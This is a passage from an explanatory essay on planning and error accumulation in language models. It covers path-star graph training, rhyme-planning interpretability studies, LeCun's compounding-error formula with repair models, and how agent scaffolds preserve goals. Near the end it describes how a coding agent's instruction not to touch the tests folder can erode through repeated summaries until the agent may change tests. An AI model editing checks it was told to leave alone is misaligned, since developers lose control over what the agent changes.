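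Next-token training always supplies the correct earlier tokens, a method called teacher-forcing. When the model has to predict 5, it already has "7 1" in its input and only needs to find the arrow that starts at 1. When it has to predict 8, it only needs the arrow that starts at 5. Bachmann and Nagarajan call this the Clever Hans cheat, after a horse that seemed to do arithmetic but was responding to its trainer's involuntary cues.

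The cheat works for every token except the first node after the start, and the model learns it quickly. The losses on the later nodes then fall almost to zero, and so do the off-diagonal terms that come from them. Because the later losses influence how the model learns the first decision only while it still gets the later tokens wrong, training can fail on this task even though it generally rewards preparation.

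That leaves the loss on the first node, which is hard to learn from. The model has to chain several look-ups, and a mistake in any one makes the answer essentially random, so a nearly correct method scores no better than guessing. If the network had ten possible operations for each of four steps, training would have to find the one combination in 10,000 that works. Bachmann and Nagarajan prove, under some assumptions about the learner, that the search time grows exponentially with the number of steps.

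Bachmann and Nagarajan tested two transformers, one trained from scratch and one a pretrained GPT-2, as well as Mamba, a recurrent model. Each model saw 200,000 examples and learned to reproduce them perfectly. On new graphs of the same shape, each picked the right arm about as often as chance, or one time in five when there were five arms. To check that the cheat was responsible, they gave the models a random first node. The models nearly always followed the arm it was on to the end, even when the goal was somewhere else.

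The model goes wrong at the first decision and then follows the wrong path perfectly, so this failure differs from the accumulation of small errors that LeCun complains about. Software that spots a mistake and backtracks would not help much, since the model has never learned which arm is better.

Two experiments with modified training support this explanation. Models trained to write the path backwards, as 8 5 1 7, solved the task because each node has only one possible predecessor. In the second experiment, Bachmann and Nagarajan replaced the earlier answer tokens with identical dummy tokens, so the model had to predict the whole path from the graph alone. The models usually failed, but they learned the task on some of the easier graphs. There they got the nodes near the goal right first and worked backwards, although the training did not specify that order.

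Bachmann and Nagarajan suggest, though they did not test it, that stories might cause the same trouble. A novelist may need to decide on a character's past before writing the opening conflict, even though the reader learns about that past later. A model that always sees the correct opening could learn to write plausible resolutions without learning to set them up.

### How much the failure proves

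In an online FAQ about the paper, Nagarajan makes more modest claims. He isn't surprised that popular language models can solve the puzzle, because the result is about whether demonstrations of a new skill are enough to teach it. He agrees that reinforcement learning or a chain of thought could get around the failure. For example, a model that first wrote "8 5 1" as its reasoning could then reverse it. He also notes that the failure depends on paths that never branch, whereas language does branch, and he expects the failure to disappear if the training data include paths of different lengths. He still worries that even a model that eventually learns to look ahead may need more data or computation than it should.

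Frydenlund had already shown in *The Mystery of the Pathological Path-star Task for Language Models* that the task is learnable with teacher-forcing in some settings. For *Language Models, Graph Searching, and Supervision Adulteration*, Frydenlund (2025) trained small eight-layer transformers, of the kind that generates text, on 100 million freshly generated examples. Ordinary training still failed, even on graphs with only nine nodes. But the models could learn the task, at least on small graphs, after any of several modest changes, including hiding some of the earlier answer tokens, training on trees that branch, mixing paths of different lengths, and naming a random node on the correct arm as the goal instead of always naming the last one.

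Random goals are the easiest case to understand. In the graph above, if the goal is 1, the model can copy it as the first step. If the goal is 5, the model has to trace back one arrow, and if the goal is 8, two. Once it has learned to trace back one arrow, it needs to add only one more, so it can learn the method step by step. Frydenlund argues that all the successful changes work by breaking the task into smaller versions of itself, and that blocking the Clever Hans cheat isn't necessary.

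In one of the failures, Frydenlund asked models to list the first node of each arm together with the node at its end before writing the answer. The models learned to find and sort the first nodes, but usually could not match them to the right ends. Matching them involves no choice between arms, only following arrows without writing down the steps in between. This resembles the two-step look-up that Allen-Zhu's models never learned. The failure suggests that the path-star task is hard because models must chain look-ups without writing them down, rather than because of planning itself.

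None of the changes worked well on larger graphs, so nobody has shown that next-token training teaches this kind of search at scale. But Bachmann and Nagarajan's result no longer supports a general claim that next-token prediction cannot teach a model to look ahead. Success seems to depend on whether the training data contain easier versions of the same problem. Ordinary text contains many of these. A collection of computer programs, for instance, will include one-line fixes as well as large rewrites.

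### Making the model predict further ahead

Another approach changes what the model has to predict. In multi-token prediction, developers train extra outputs to predict several future tokens from the same activations, and usually drop these outputs after training. Frydenlund tried a related method, in which the model learns to rank the remaining nodes of the correct path by how soon they come, and all other nodes below them. At the first decision in the example above, the correct ranking is 1, then 5, then 8, then everything else. This directly trains the model to take the whole path into account at the first decision, and it worked better than two simpler ways of predicting several nodes at once.

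*Next-Latent Prediction Transformers Learn Compact World Models* (Teoh, Tomar and colleagues, 2025) trains a small second network alongside the transformer. This network predicts the transformer's final vector at the next position from its final vector at the current position and the actual next token. The paper proves that if both networks predicted perfectly, each final vector would contain everything in the past text that matters for predicting the rest. Ordinary next-token training does not guarantee this, because attention can look up earlier tokens at any time, so the transformer need not compute what they imply until a prediction depends on it.

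The second network is used only during training, so the finished model is an ordinary transformer. Teoh and colleagues report that it does better on tests of planning and reasoning than models trained with the standard next-token loss. If they are right, the same architecture can learn some ability to look ahead that the standard loss does not teach it.

In *Thinking into the Future*, Noci, Bachmann and colleagues (2026) go further by letting the model look ahead while it is running. Their example is a small Sudoku in which the first empty cell could be 1 or 3. A later cell can only be 3, so the first must be 1, but a model that fills in the cells in order has to choose a value for the first cell before it writes the later one.

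Before the model writes a token, latent lookahead feeds the network's final vector back in as if it were another token, and repeats this several times. The first of these hidden vectors is trained to predict the next token, the second to predict the one after that, and so on. Each hidden vector can also attend to the ones before and after it, so what the model works out about a later token can change its prediction for an earlier one.

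The experiments compared this with ordinary training and with pause tokens, which are dummy tokens that give the model extra computation but no lookahead targets. All three used a two-layer transformer trained from scratch. The figures are percentages of correct answers.

| Task | Ordinary training | Pause tokens | Latent lookahead |
|---|---|---|---|
| 4×4 Sudoku | 78.0 | 86.0 | 93.5 |
| 9×9 Sudoku | 12.5 | 12.5 | 35.5 |
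| Finding which of two nodes a graph connects to the start | 80.5 | 82.5 | 91.8 |
| 7×7 mazes | 18.5 | 19.5 | 21.5 |

Adding layers to an ordinary transformer did not close the gap. On the small Sudoku, it scored 80% with 32 layers, hardly better than with two. Multi-token prediction helped at first, but its accuracy levelled off as the number of predicted tokens increased, while latent lookahead kept improving.

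The gain of three percentage points on mazes is too small to mean much, because the test set had only about 200 mazes and the gain amounts to about six of them. The training sets were also small, with 1,800 to 3,600 puzzles for each size of Sudoku, so the ordinary models might have done better with more examples. When Noci and colleagues added latent lookahead to two pretrained language models of up to 1 billion parameters, results on maths and logic were mixed, with little overall change. The pretrained models seemed to have trouble learning to look ahead in this way. The method is promising for puzzles, but there is little evidence yet that it improves pretrained language models.

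### Why a readable future word is not a plan

These experiments show what training can and cannot teach in artificial tasks. To find out whether real language models look ahead, researchers have examined the models' activations during writing, often with a probe, a simple classifier trained to predict some fact from those activations. If a probe can identify a word that the model will write eight tokens later, the model may have planned that word, but the probe's success alone does not prove it.

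Hanna and Ameisen (2026) explain in *Latent Planning Emerges with Scale* why a model isn't necessarily planning just because a probe can predict its future output. A probe could easily predict the output of a model that counts 0, 2, 4, 6, or of one that always writes the same word, but neither model needs a plan. Probes can also pick up information that the network itself never uses. The signal a probe finds might just be one of Wu and colleagues' breadcrumbs.

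Hanna and Ameisen set two conditions for what they call latent planning. The first is forward planning, in which the model has an internal representation of a later word that causes it to write that word. The second is backward planning, in which the same representation also causes the model to write something beforehand that leads up to the word. In "The capital of Texas is Austin", a model may already represent Austin when it reaches "Texas", and removing the representation might stop it from writing "Austin". That would not be backward planning, because the model would write "is" whatever the capital was called.

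Testing these conditions means changing the representation and seeing what happens to the text. Rhyming couplets are useful for this because the second line has to end with a word that rhymes with the first, and a good writer prepares for that ending.

The best-known example comes from a 2025 Anthropic study of Claude 3.5 Haiku. The researchers gave the model the line "He saw a carrot and had to grab it", and it continued with "His hunger was like a starving rabbit". *What's the Plan?* (Maar, Paperno and colleagues, 2026) reports that they found activity representing "rabbit" at the line break, before the model had written any of the second line. When they suppressed that activity, the model wrote "His hunger was a powerful habit" instead. When they inserted a representation of "green", the line ended with "green", which does not rhyme with "grab it".

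Changing the planned word also changed the words before it, so the example meets both of Hanna and Ameisen's conditions. But the evidence is a few examples from one model whose weights are not public. Three studies in 2026 looked for the same thing in open models.

### Three studies of open models

Maar and colleagues tested 23 models with 1 to 32 billion parameters from the Gemma 2, Gemma 3, Qwen3 and Llama 3 families. They averaged a model's activations at the end of many first lines with one rhyme, such as "pain", and subtracted the average for another, such as "sick". Adding the difference to the activations at a single position in a new poem, a technique called steering, should push the model from the second rhyme to the first.

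Steering towards a new rhyme worked in nearly all the models, often producing that rhyme about as frequently as the model normally rhymes. It also changed the middle of the line. After a first line ending in "wing", Gemma 2 9B normally wrote "Soaring above where true joy will sing". When steered towards "-ight", it wrote "Soaring above bathed in a golden light".

To check whether the earlier words prepared for the rhyme, Maar and colleagues deleted the first line and the last word of the second, then had the model fill in the missing word. All the models restored the original rhyme more often than chance. In a separate test with short questions, pushing a model towards a different answer also changed whether it wrote "a" or "an" beforehand. Maar and colleagues conclude that implicit planning is universal among these models, even at 1 billion parameters.

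Shared subject matter could explain part of the effect more simply than planning does. If the first line ends in "night", both lines are probably about darkness, which makes "light" a likely last word for the second even without a plan to rhyme. The steering vectors might also carry some of this subject matter. The results with "a" and "an" are harder to explain this way.

Hanna and Ameisen examined five Qwen-3 models with 0.6 to 14 billion parameters. They used transcoders, auxiliary networks that break a model's activity into features, most of which respond to one recognisable concept. In one test, the models had to continue prompts such as "Someone who handles financial records is", where the expected answer is "an accountant". The 14-billion-parameter model chose "an" in more than 80% of the cases that called for it, while the two smallest always chose "a".

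The successful model had features for "accountant" that were active before it wrote the article. Turning these features off made "an" less likely. In models that had failed, making the features five times as strong made "an" much more likely. Neither change had much effect when the right article was "a", which the model tends to write anyway. The features worked largely through other features that promote a particular article, so the effect doesn't come only from "accountant" and "an" being stored in similar ways. The models with 4 and 8 billion parameters seemed to have an incomplete version of the same mechanism.

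Couplets were harder for the models. The 14-billion-parameter model rhymed correctly about 60% of the time, and Hanna and Ameisen could often change the rhyme by altering features at the end of the first line. But when they did, the words the model wrote before the new rhyme led to it no better than the original words had. They conclude that these models plan forwards and seldom backwards. The model writes most of the second line with little preparation and looks back for the rhyme only near the end. The larger models did have a few features that prepared for a short phrase, such as "in the night".

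Ma and Rui (2026), in *Where's the Plan?*, tested 14 models from the Qwen3, Gemma 3 and Llama 3 families, with up to 70 billion parameters. They took pairs of first lines that differed only in the last word, such as "fright" and "fear". They copied a model's activations from its run on one line into its run on the other, either at the last word or at the line break after it, and counted how often the second line rhymed with the last word of the line they had copied from. The table gives the percentages when they copied the activations of every layer.

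| Model | Copied at the last word | Copied at the line break |
|---|---|---|
| Qwen3 32B | 76 | 1 |
| Llama 3.1 70B | 75 | 2 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 90 | 0 |
| Gemma 3 27B | 85 | 67 |

Gemma 3 27B was the only one of the 14 models in which the line break had a clear effect. Around layer 30, the information that controls the rhyme moves from the last word to the line break, and five attention heads do most of the moving. Yet in the largest model of each family, probes could read the coming rhyme much better at the line break than at the positions after it. The Qwen and Llama models had this information at the line break but did not use it, which is the problem with probes that Hanna and Ameisen describe. Ma and Rui used only five pairs of lines, but the differences in the table are too large for this to matter much.

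### What the three studies disagree about

Maar and colleagues find planning in every model they tested, Hanna and Ameisen find little of it in couplets, and Ma and Rui find a planning site at the line break only in Gemma 3 27B. The measurements conflict less than these conclusions do. Maar and colleagues could steer all their models at the last word of the first line, but steering at the line break had a pronounced effect only in Gemma 2 9B and Gemma 3 27B. Ma and Rui did not test Gemma 2. They also repeated their main comparison using steering and got the same pattern.

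Maar and colleagues take the effect of a change at the last word as evidence that the activity there represents the planned rhyme. Ma and Rui say that most models simply refer back to the rhyme word throughout the second line. Ma and Rui have the better argument on this point. Changing the activations at "fright" to resemble those at "fear" is not very different from changing the word in the prompt, and we would expect a model to rhyme with a different word if the prompt were different. A transformer also has little need to store the rhyme at the line break when attention can look up "fright" from any later position, which fits Teoh and colleagues' point about putting off work.

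Backward planning is a separate matter, because a model that looks up the rhyme word early in the line could still choose its next words to suit it. The two studies that tested for backward planning used different methods. Maar and colleagues removed the first line before asking for the last word again, so only the second line could suggest the rhyme. Hanna and Ameisen left the first line in place and kept pushing the model towards the new rhyme, which may have hidden any weaker effect of the words in between. They may therefore have missed some planning, while Maar and colleagues may have counted shared subject matter as planning. Running both tests on the same couplets would help to settle this.

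The studies agree more than their titles suggest. Larger models generally do better on these tests, and a model with 14 billion parameters can easily choose an article to suit the next noun. Maar and colleagues also found that base models showed the same basic effects as the instruction-tuned versions, though they were usually worse at rhyming and planning. So next-token training does teach models to look ahead to some extent, probably because the people who wrote the text chose "an" with a noun in mind.

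### A few words ahead

These plans are very short. The planned noun usually comes right after its article. In Ma and Rui's couplets, the rhyme came about eight tokens after the line break on average. When they tried the same kind of probe on ordinary text, it predicted the token eight places ahead no better than a guess based on token frequency. Eight tokens is less than 0.01% of the output of an agent that writes 100,000 tokens during a task.

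The plans also concern the model's own text, while long-horizon goals can concern events outside it. A plan to end a line with "rabbit" is about one word the model will write. An agent trying to make a software test pass needs something to happen outside the text, and it may have to give up several approaches on the way. These studies give no evidence that a model keeps such a goal in its activations, and it doesn't have to while the instruction is in the context window. Short plans could be enough if the text keeps directing them toward the same goal.

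The evidence may understate what the strongest models can do. The largest model in the three studies has 70 billion parameters, and none of the models tested is a frontier model of late 2026. Larger models tended to look ahead more. The tests also looked only for plans about particular words. A model might represent the structure of a whole program before writing its first line, and a test for rhymes would not detect that. Neural networks can learn to look ahead, as researchers have found in one that plays chess.

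Hanna and Ameisen suggest one reason why next-token training might teach so little planning. During training, a model that fails to plan for "accountant" and predicts "a" incurs a small loss on that token, but the text then supplies the correct "an", and the model can continue as if it had planned properly. When the model generates its own text, it has to continue from "a", either by writing "a accountant" or by finding another word that fits, such as "bookkeeper".

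## Whether small errors add up until long tasks fail

LeCun thinks language models are doomed because they have to continue from their own mistakes, and every token in a long answer is another chance to make one.

### The formula

LeCun's 2024 slides use $e$ for the probability that a token takes the answer outside the set of correct answers. The probability that an answer of $n$ tokens is correct is then

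$$P(\text{correct}) = (1-e)^n$$

which shrinks exponentially as the answer gets longer. The slides call this "not fixable (without a major redesign)". In a thread that the Japanese page *自己回帰モデルのLLMは必ず誤る* reproduces, he grants that training can make $e$ smaller but says it cannot eliminate the problem.

The arithmetic is correct, but it assumes that errors are independent, meaning that each token has the same chance of being wrong whatever came before it. It also assumes that nothing can repair an error. A later version of the slide, quoted in PPC Land's *LeCun calls auto regressive LLMs doomed at NYU seminar*, adds the words "assuming independence of errors". *Autoregressive Errors are Independent?* (Sawtell-Rickson, 2025) reports that LeCun called independence a strong assumption in a 2024 interview.

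The formula also works for the steps of a task, such as commands or calculations. Sinha, Arun and colleagues (2025), in *The Illusion of Diminishing Returns*, turn it around to find the number of steps $H$ after which the success rate has fallen to $s$, if the accuracy per step is $p$:

$$H = \frac{\ln s}{\ln p}$$

With 99% accuracy per step, the success rate falls to 50% after about 69 steps. With 99.9% it takes 693 steps, and with 99.99% it takes 6,931. Going from 99% to 99.9% would hardly show on a test of single steps, but it makes the task a model can complete half the time ten times as long. Sinha and colleagues therefore draw an optimistic conclusion from the same formula, that slow progress on short tests is compatible with the rapid growth in measured time horizons. However, if the required success rate is 90% instead of 50%, a model with 99.9% accuracy can only handle tasks of up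 to about 105 steps.

Arbuzov, Dong and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Exponential Decay*, object that most tokens hardly matter. They cite a finding that only about 9% of tokens in natural text depend much on distant context, and propose separate error rates for these key tokens and the rest. Suppose a text of 10,000 tokens has 900 key tokens, each with a 0.1% chance of being wrong, and the others are always right. The whole text would then be correct 41% of the time. If all 10,000 tokens had that error rate, it would be correct less than 0.01% of the time.

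This is a large improvement, but the decline is still exponential if key tokens stay at 9% of the text. Arbuzov and colleagues suggest that the number of key tokens grows more slowly than the text or eventually stops growing, but nobody has measured this on a single benchmark. It seems doubtful for agents, because an agent that keeps running into new obstacles will face a growing number of important decisions as it works.

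### Adding a chance of repair

Suppose a system catches and repairs a share $c$ of its errors before they do any damage. The success rate after $n$ steps becomes

$$(1 - e(1-c))^n$$

and the table shows how many steps it takes to fall to 50%.

| Accuracy per step | No repair | 90% of errors repaired | 99% of errors repaired |
|---|---|---|---|
| 99% | 69 | 693 | 6,931 |
| 99.9% | 693 | 6,931 | 69,314 |
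| 99.99% | 6,931 | 69,314 | 693,147 |

A model that repairs nine in ten of its errors is as likely to finish a long task as one that makes a tenth as many errors and repairs none. Its chance of success still falls exponentially as tasks get longer, because some errors are permanent.

If the system can eventually repair any error, the success rate stops falling altogether. Miranda (2026), in *Autoregressive Models + LLMs Exponential Error-Compounding Argument*, suggests a model with two states, on track and off track. At each step, a run that is on track leaves it with probability $e$, and a run that is off track returns with probability $r$. The chance of being on track after $n$ steps is

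$$P_n = \frac{r}{e+r} + \frac{e}{e+r}(1-e-r)^n$$

If $r$ is zero, this is LeCun's formula. If $e$ is 1% and $r$ is 10%, the chance levels off at about 91% and is the same after a million steps as after a hundred.

Models recover from some errors. *From Decorative to Load-Bearing* (2026) took chains of thought that had led to correct answers, corrupted one step and made the model continue from there. The model corrected the error in 27% of cases and reached the right answer without correcting it in another 45%. The other 28% ended in a wrong answer, or 43% under a simpler scoring method. The model could already answer these questions, and in some cases it may not have needed the corrupted step.

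But *The Horizon Gap*, the survey of research on long-horizon agents, reports that when models review their own reasoning without any outside check, their accuracy does not reliably improve and sometimes gets worse. One hypothesis in the survey is that stronger models make fewer but deeper errors, which they are worse at finding. If so, $c$ would fall as $e$ falls, and better models would gain less than the table suggests.

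Even after clear feedback, a model can become more likely to repeat a failed action. *Feedback That Backfires* (2026) tested six small models on calls to software tools. After a call failed with an error message, the models' most likely output was exactly the same call in 19% of cases, up from 0% before the attempt. Most of the increase came from the call now being in the text, where the model could copy it.

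### What the theory of imitation predicts

Researchers who train machines to copy human experts worried about accumulating errors long before LeCun did. A self-driving car that learns from good drivers sees few examples of how to get back from the edge of the road. If it makes an error with probability $\varepsilon$ at each of $H$ steps, the chance of at least one error is up to $\varepsilon H$, and one error can spoil up to $H$ steps. The expected loss can therefore be as high as $\varepsilon H^2$, so doubling the length of the drive can quadruple the loss.

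Foster, Block and Misra (2024), in *Is Behavior Cloning All You Need?*, show that imitation does not have to work this badly. The classic analysis counts wrong actions, whereas the next-token loss depends on the probability of the whole text, so training fits the model to whole texts and not just to separate tokens. If one of the models that training can choose from matches the source exactly, then with probability at least $1-\delta$

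$$D^2 \le \frac{2 \ln(|\Pi|/\delta)}{N}$$

Here $D$ is the Hellinger distance, which measures how much the trained model's distribution of whole texts differs from the source's. $|\Pi|$ is the number of models to choose from, and $N$ is the number of training texts. The length of the texts does not appear in the formula. On any task, the trained model's success rate is at most $D$ below the source's. If $\ln(|\Pi|/\delta)$ is 1,000 and there are a million training texts, the gap in success rate is at most 4.5 percentage points, whether each text has 100 tokens or 100,000.

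In experiments with a simulated walking robot and an Atari game, the imitators did no worse on longer runs, which is consistent with the theory. Results for text-generating transformers were similar but less clear.

The theorem requires the model to use the same weights at every step, as transformers do. It also requires training examples as long as the task, but few texts record every step of a month-long project. Finally, training has to find the model with the lowest loss, which it fails to do on path-star graphs.

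The most important condition is that one of the available models matches the source exactly. A network of limited size is unlikely to match human writing exactly. *Computational-Statistical Tradeoffs at the Next-Token Prediction Barrier* (Rohatgi, Block and colleagues, 2025) shows that the penalty for length can return without this condition. In its example, the best available model has a squared distance of at most $\varepsilon^2$ from the source, but next-token training selects one whose squared distance is $\varepsilon^2 H$, up to a constant factor.

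Small errors can add up because the training loss is summed over tokens. Suppose one model matches the source on 999 texts out of 1,000 but gives every token of the last text a tiny probability, while another is slightly wrong at every token of every text. When texts are long, the first model's loss on that one text becomes so large that training may favor the second model, whose small errors then accumulate when it writes.

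Rohatgi and colleagues prove that changing the loss cannot remove this penalty as long as the loss is a sum over separate tokens. The training data contain enough information to avoid the penalty, but the known method for doing so is impractical. Under a standard cryptographic assumption, they also show that no efficient algorithm can do much better, even for a very simple class of models. These are worst-case results, so they do not show how fast errors grow in any real model. But they mean that more text and better optimisation may not be enough to make a pure predictor reliable over long tasks.

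### Errors that lead to more errors

Sinha and colleagues tested models on a task whose prompt supplies the plan and the necessary knowledge, so a model can fail only at carrying out the steps. The prompt contains a dictionary that pairs five-letter words with numbers between −99 and 99. Each turn names a word, and the model has to look up its number and add it to a running total.

The researchers tested seven Qwen3 and Gemma 3 models with 4 to 32 billion parameters, which had to answer without writing out their reasoning. All but the smallest were nearly perfect on the first turn, but the best, Qwen3 32B, had less than a 50% chance of getting through 15 turns without an error. A model with a constant accuracy of 99% per turn would have about a 50% chance of getting through 69.

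So accuracy must have fallen as the task went on. Sinha and colleagues scored each addition separately, so an old mistake in the total did not count again on later turns. To find out why accuracy fell, they replaced the models' earlier answers with histories containing a chosen share of wrong answers. At turn 100, accuracy was lower than at the start even when the whole history was correct, so the length of the text caused some of the drop. Accuracy fell further when the history contained more errors, which they call the self-conditioning effect.

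Larger models stayed accurate for more turns, and models with more than 200 billion parameters were nearly perfect at turn 100 when the history contained no errors. But their accuracy still fell as the share of errors in the history rose, so size alone did not eliminate self-conditioning. We would expect a good text predictor to do this, because someone who got the last 30 sums wrong will probably get the next one wrong.

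In this test, Qwen3 models trained through reinforcement learning to reason before answering were as accurate at turn 100 when every earlier answer was wrong as when every one was right. The training may have made them less likely to continue a pattern of wrong answers, or they may have worked out each turn afresh, since their reasoning did not refer back to old answers. Prompting ordinary models to write a chain of thought did not eliminate the effect of earlier errors.

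Deleting old turns from the context also helped, because each addition needs only the latest total. Other tasks need more of the history. *Long-Horizon State Tracking in LLMs* (2026) had a model compute an MD5 hash, a kind of digital fingerprint, through 196 tool calls that each depended on the one before. The model could do this when its earlier reasoning stayed in the context, but its success rate collapsed without it.

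LeCun's formula overestimates the chance of success when one error makes later errors more likely. *The Deterministic Horizon* (2026) found that an error at one step made an error at the next more likely, and that the error rate rose by about 0.1 percentage points per step over chains of up to 60 steps. At that rate, a run that starts with 99% accuracy per step falls to a 50% chance of success after 28 steps, compared with 69 if accuracy stayed at 99%.

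### Tests on newer models

In *Pigeonholing*, Nam, Chidambaram and colleagues (2026) nearly repeated the self-conditioning experiment on stronger models. They gave GPT-4.1, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and Gemini 2.5 Pro spatial reasoning problems, presented a wrong answer as the model's own earlier reply, and asked again. Accuracy fell by 37% on average. In smaller models, one wrong answer lowered accuracy by 10–42%, and five lowered it by 24–62%.

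Gemini 2.5 Pro's accuracy also fell, even though it thinks before it answers, so thinking does not fully prevent the decline. Unlike the running total, this test repeats the same question, so a model can go wrong just by repeating its answer.

Training can reduce the effect. When Nam and colleagues included wrong answers in the context during reinforcement learning, small models coped with their earlier errors much better than after ordinary reinforcement learning, but they did not necessarily get better at correcting their own answers. Wu, Kapur and colleagues (2025) found that supervised training on reasoning with artificial errors barely helped (*Synthetic Error Injection Fails to Elicit Self-Correction In Language Models*). The artificial errors were too unlike the models' own, and even when a model noticed its mistake, it often made it again.

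An error can also persist without causing others. Serval (2026), in *Context Injection and Long-Horizon Reliability*, had Qwen3 8B, with thinking turned off, process 400 records in a row and number each one. Over 20 runs, the model numbered all 8,000 records correctly. Serval then secretly added ten to one of the model's numbers. In all 20 runs, the count was still exactly ten too high 16 to 20 steps later. When each new message included the correct count, the model returned to it within two steps every time.

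After step 200 in the undisturbed runs, the model was about six times as likely as before to make its first mistake in recognising a repeated record, while its numbering stayed perfect. A single error rate $e$ for the whole task would hide this difference.

Some tasks get harder with length even if every earlier step is right. Koplow, Galanti and Poggio (2026), in *Tool Use Reduces Depth-Induced Collapse in OOD Reasoning*, gave models the first terms of a logical formula and some new data, and asked for the next term. With 15 known terms, Sol 5.6 was right 10 out of 10 times and Claude Opus 4.8 was right 6 out of 10 times. With 127 terms, each was right only 3 out of 100 times, even with high reasoning effort. When they could write and run code, Sol was right 50 out of 50 times and Opus 49 out of 50. The models could find the method but could not reliably carry out such a long calculation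 in text.

*The Deterministic Horizon* and Koplow and colleagues both measure a decline that LeCun's constant $e$ does not account for. But reasoning about the current situation can still greatly reduce errors. *Computation, Not Memory* (2026) compared commands that models issued after identical histories. When the models reasoned before issuing a command, the rate of rule violations fell from 49% to 6% for Qwen3 8B and from 40% to 4% for Qwen3.5 9B. Placing an accurate table of the current state right before the command lowered the rates only to 32% and 16%, respectively. Having the right information in view was not enough, because the models also needed to work out what it implied.

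### A million steps without an error

*Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) describes a system that used GPT-4.1 mini, a small OpenAI model, to solve the Towers of Hanoi, a puzzle of moving a stack of disks between three pegs. The puzzle takes 1,048,575 moves with 20 disks, and the system made every move correctly.

Each call to the model covers one move. The prompt contains the strategy, the previous move and the current position of the disks, so the model never sees a long history. The error rate per move stayed about the same as the number of disks grew. For each move, the software collects several answers, discards any that are too long or badly formatted, and accepts the first answer to lead every other by three votes. If the model is right with probability $p$ and there is only one competing wrong answer, a required lead of $k$ votes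 gives the right move with probability

$$\frac{1}{1 + \left(\frac{1-p}{p}\right)^k}$$

With a required lead of three votes, the system picks the wrong move about once in 970,000 moves at 99% accuracy and about once in a billion at 99.9%. The required lead grows with the logarithm of the number of moves, so a much longer task needs only a few more votes per move.

The puzzle is unusually well suited to this method. The strategy is known, the whole state fits in a short prompt, and a simple program could solve it without a language model. Most projects do not divide into a million small steps that are easy to describe in isolation. Voting also fails if the model keeps making the same mistake. Sinha and colleagues found that voting helped only a little in the running-total task.

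This result is hard to reconcile with LeCun's "not fixable", because GPT-4.1 mini is an ordinary autoregressive model and the only additions were a loop, a filter and a count of votes. LeCun could reply, as he does about search, that this is no longer a pure language model, but then his argument would not apply to most agents either.

### What is left of the argument

Writing out the reasoning usually makes answers to hard problems more reliable, as it did in Kurtulush's maths tests. If every extra token were another chance of permanent failure, it should make them less reliable. In the test by Sinha and colleagues, GPT-5 could add up 2,176 numbers in a single turn and be right at least 80% of the time. With a constant error rate and no repair, that would require about 99.99% accuracy per addition. The formula can fit such results if $e$ is small enough, but then it no longer implies that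 long answers are bound to fail.

The argument that errors compound still holds for errors that can't be undone. *Limits of Reliability and Scaling in Language Models* (2026) treats an error as terminal only when the model has made a commitment that leaves it unable to reach the target. If each step carries a fixed risk of such an error, the success rate still falls exponentially, but $e$ now excludes mistakes that the agent can fix, and $n$ counts only the steps where a permanent mistake is possible.

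An agent that edits a copy of some code and runs tests after each change takes few steps it can't undo, even over thousands of edits, but an agent that sends payments takes one with every transfer. If each payment has an independent 99.9% chance of going to the right account, the agent has only about a 37% chance of making 1,000 payments without sending one to the wrong account.

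## How tools and notes carry a goal, and how well agents keep to it

An agent that makes 1,000 payments also has to keep track of whom it is paying and why, through to the last one. Its weights hold no record of the job, so the goal lasts only while the scaffold supplies text from which the network can infer what to do.

### One turn of the loop

Suppose a developer tells a coding agent, "Make the failing checkout test pass, but don't change anything in the tests folder." The scaffold puts this instruction at the start of the context window, along with descriptions of the model's tools, such as one for opening files and one for running commands.

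The model first writes some reasoning, perhaps that it should see the error before changing anything. Then it writes a tool call, a piece of text in a fixed format that names a tool and the input for it. The scaffold recognises the format, pauses text generation, runs the test and appends the output, which shows that the checkout total was 107 instead of 100. In the next round, the model's input contains the instruction, its earlier reasoning, its tool call and this result. The model writes that some code may be adding a 7% tax that isn't included in the test's correct total, and makes another tool call to open the file that calculates prices. The loop continues until the model writes a final answer without a tool call, or until the agent reaches its time or token limit.

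This is ordinary autoregressive generation, except that some of the text comes from the computer instead of the model. If the first fix fails, the failure appears in the context, and a network that can predict what a competent programmer would do next will try something else. An agent can therefore get past obstacles without storing a plan, as long as each new step takes the goal and the latest result into account.

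### The goal has to stay in view

A language model can attend to the instruction each time it generates a token, so an agent that writes 50,000 tokens can refer to its goal 50,000 times. It may not use the instruction well, though, because the instruction competes for attention with a growing amount of other text.

The attention formula gives an idea of how strong this competition is. Suppose the instruction takes up 40 tokens out of $n$, and all the other tokens have the same score. For an attention head to give the instruction half of its weight, the instruction's tokens have to score higher than the rest by

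$$\ln\frac{n-40}{40}$$

The required gap is about 3.2 for a text of 1,000 tokens and 7.8 for one of 100,000, so a hundred times as much text requires a gap about two and a half times as large. Real attention heads don't divide their weight so neatly, but the calculation suggests that a long text dilutes the goal slowly.

The network can also infer the goal from the rest of the window, much as it infers from Ray's lie that he is dishonest. If the scaffold deleted the developer's instruction halfway through, the error message and the half-finished fix would still suggest that someone wants the test to pass, but not that the tests folder is off limits. A restriction that the agent has obeyed so far may leave no trace in its work, so it is easier to lose than the main goal.

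### When the window fills up

Suppose a model has a context window of 200,000 tokens. The instruction and tool descriptions use 5,000, and each step adds 400 tokens of reasoning and commands and 1,600 tokens of results. The window is full after 97 steps. A single command that prints a 40,000-token log takes up as much space as 20 steps.

When the context window fills, a sensible scaffold keeps the instruction and has the model summarize the rest. Dropping the oldest text would delete the instruction. If the summary takes 3,000 tokens, the agent has room for another 96 steps before it needs another summary, so a 1,000-step job needs ten summaries.

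Each summary is based partly on the one before it, so a detail left out of one is lost from those that follow. If a detail has a 95% chance of surviving each summary, it has only about a 60% chance of surviving all ten. Keeping the original instruction word for word doesn't protect the requirements that users often add later. If the developer writes at step 60 that customers in Norway need a separate invoice, that requirement appears only in the text that the model summarizes.

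A summary can also change a requirement without dropping it. "Don't change anything in the tests folder" might become "avoid changing tests where possible", which a later summary might shorten to "tests mostly unchanged". That last version describes the state of the work and no longer forbids anything. Summaries cause these problems because whoever writes one has to guess which details will matter. While the full text is in the context window, the model can attend to a detail when a decision depends on it.

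An agent can avoid some of this by writing what it has learned to a file outside the context window and opening the file when needed, even in a later session. This helps only if the agent records the right things and remembers to check the file. Notes can also go out of date. The note "all tests pass" was true at step 300, but an edit at step 340 may have broken two of them. *StateM* (2026) cites research in which long-lived agents made errors with information that changes or has to be inferred, even when they had extra text memory. A wrong entry can be worse than a missing one. When Serval secretly altered one number in a model's count, the model carried the error through every later step.

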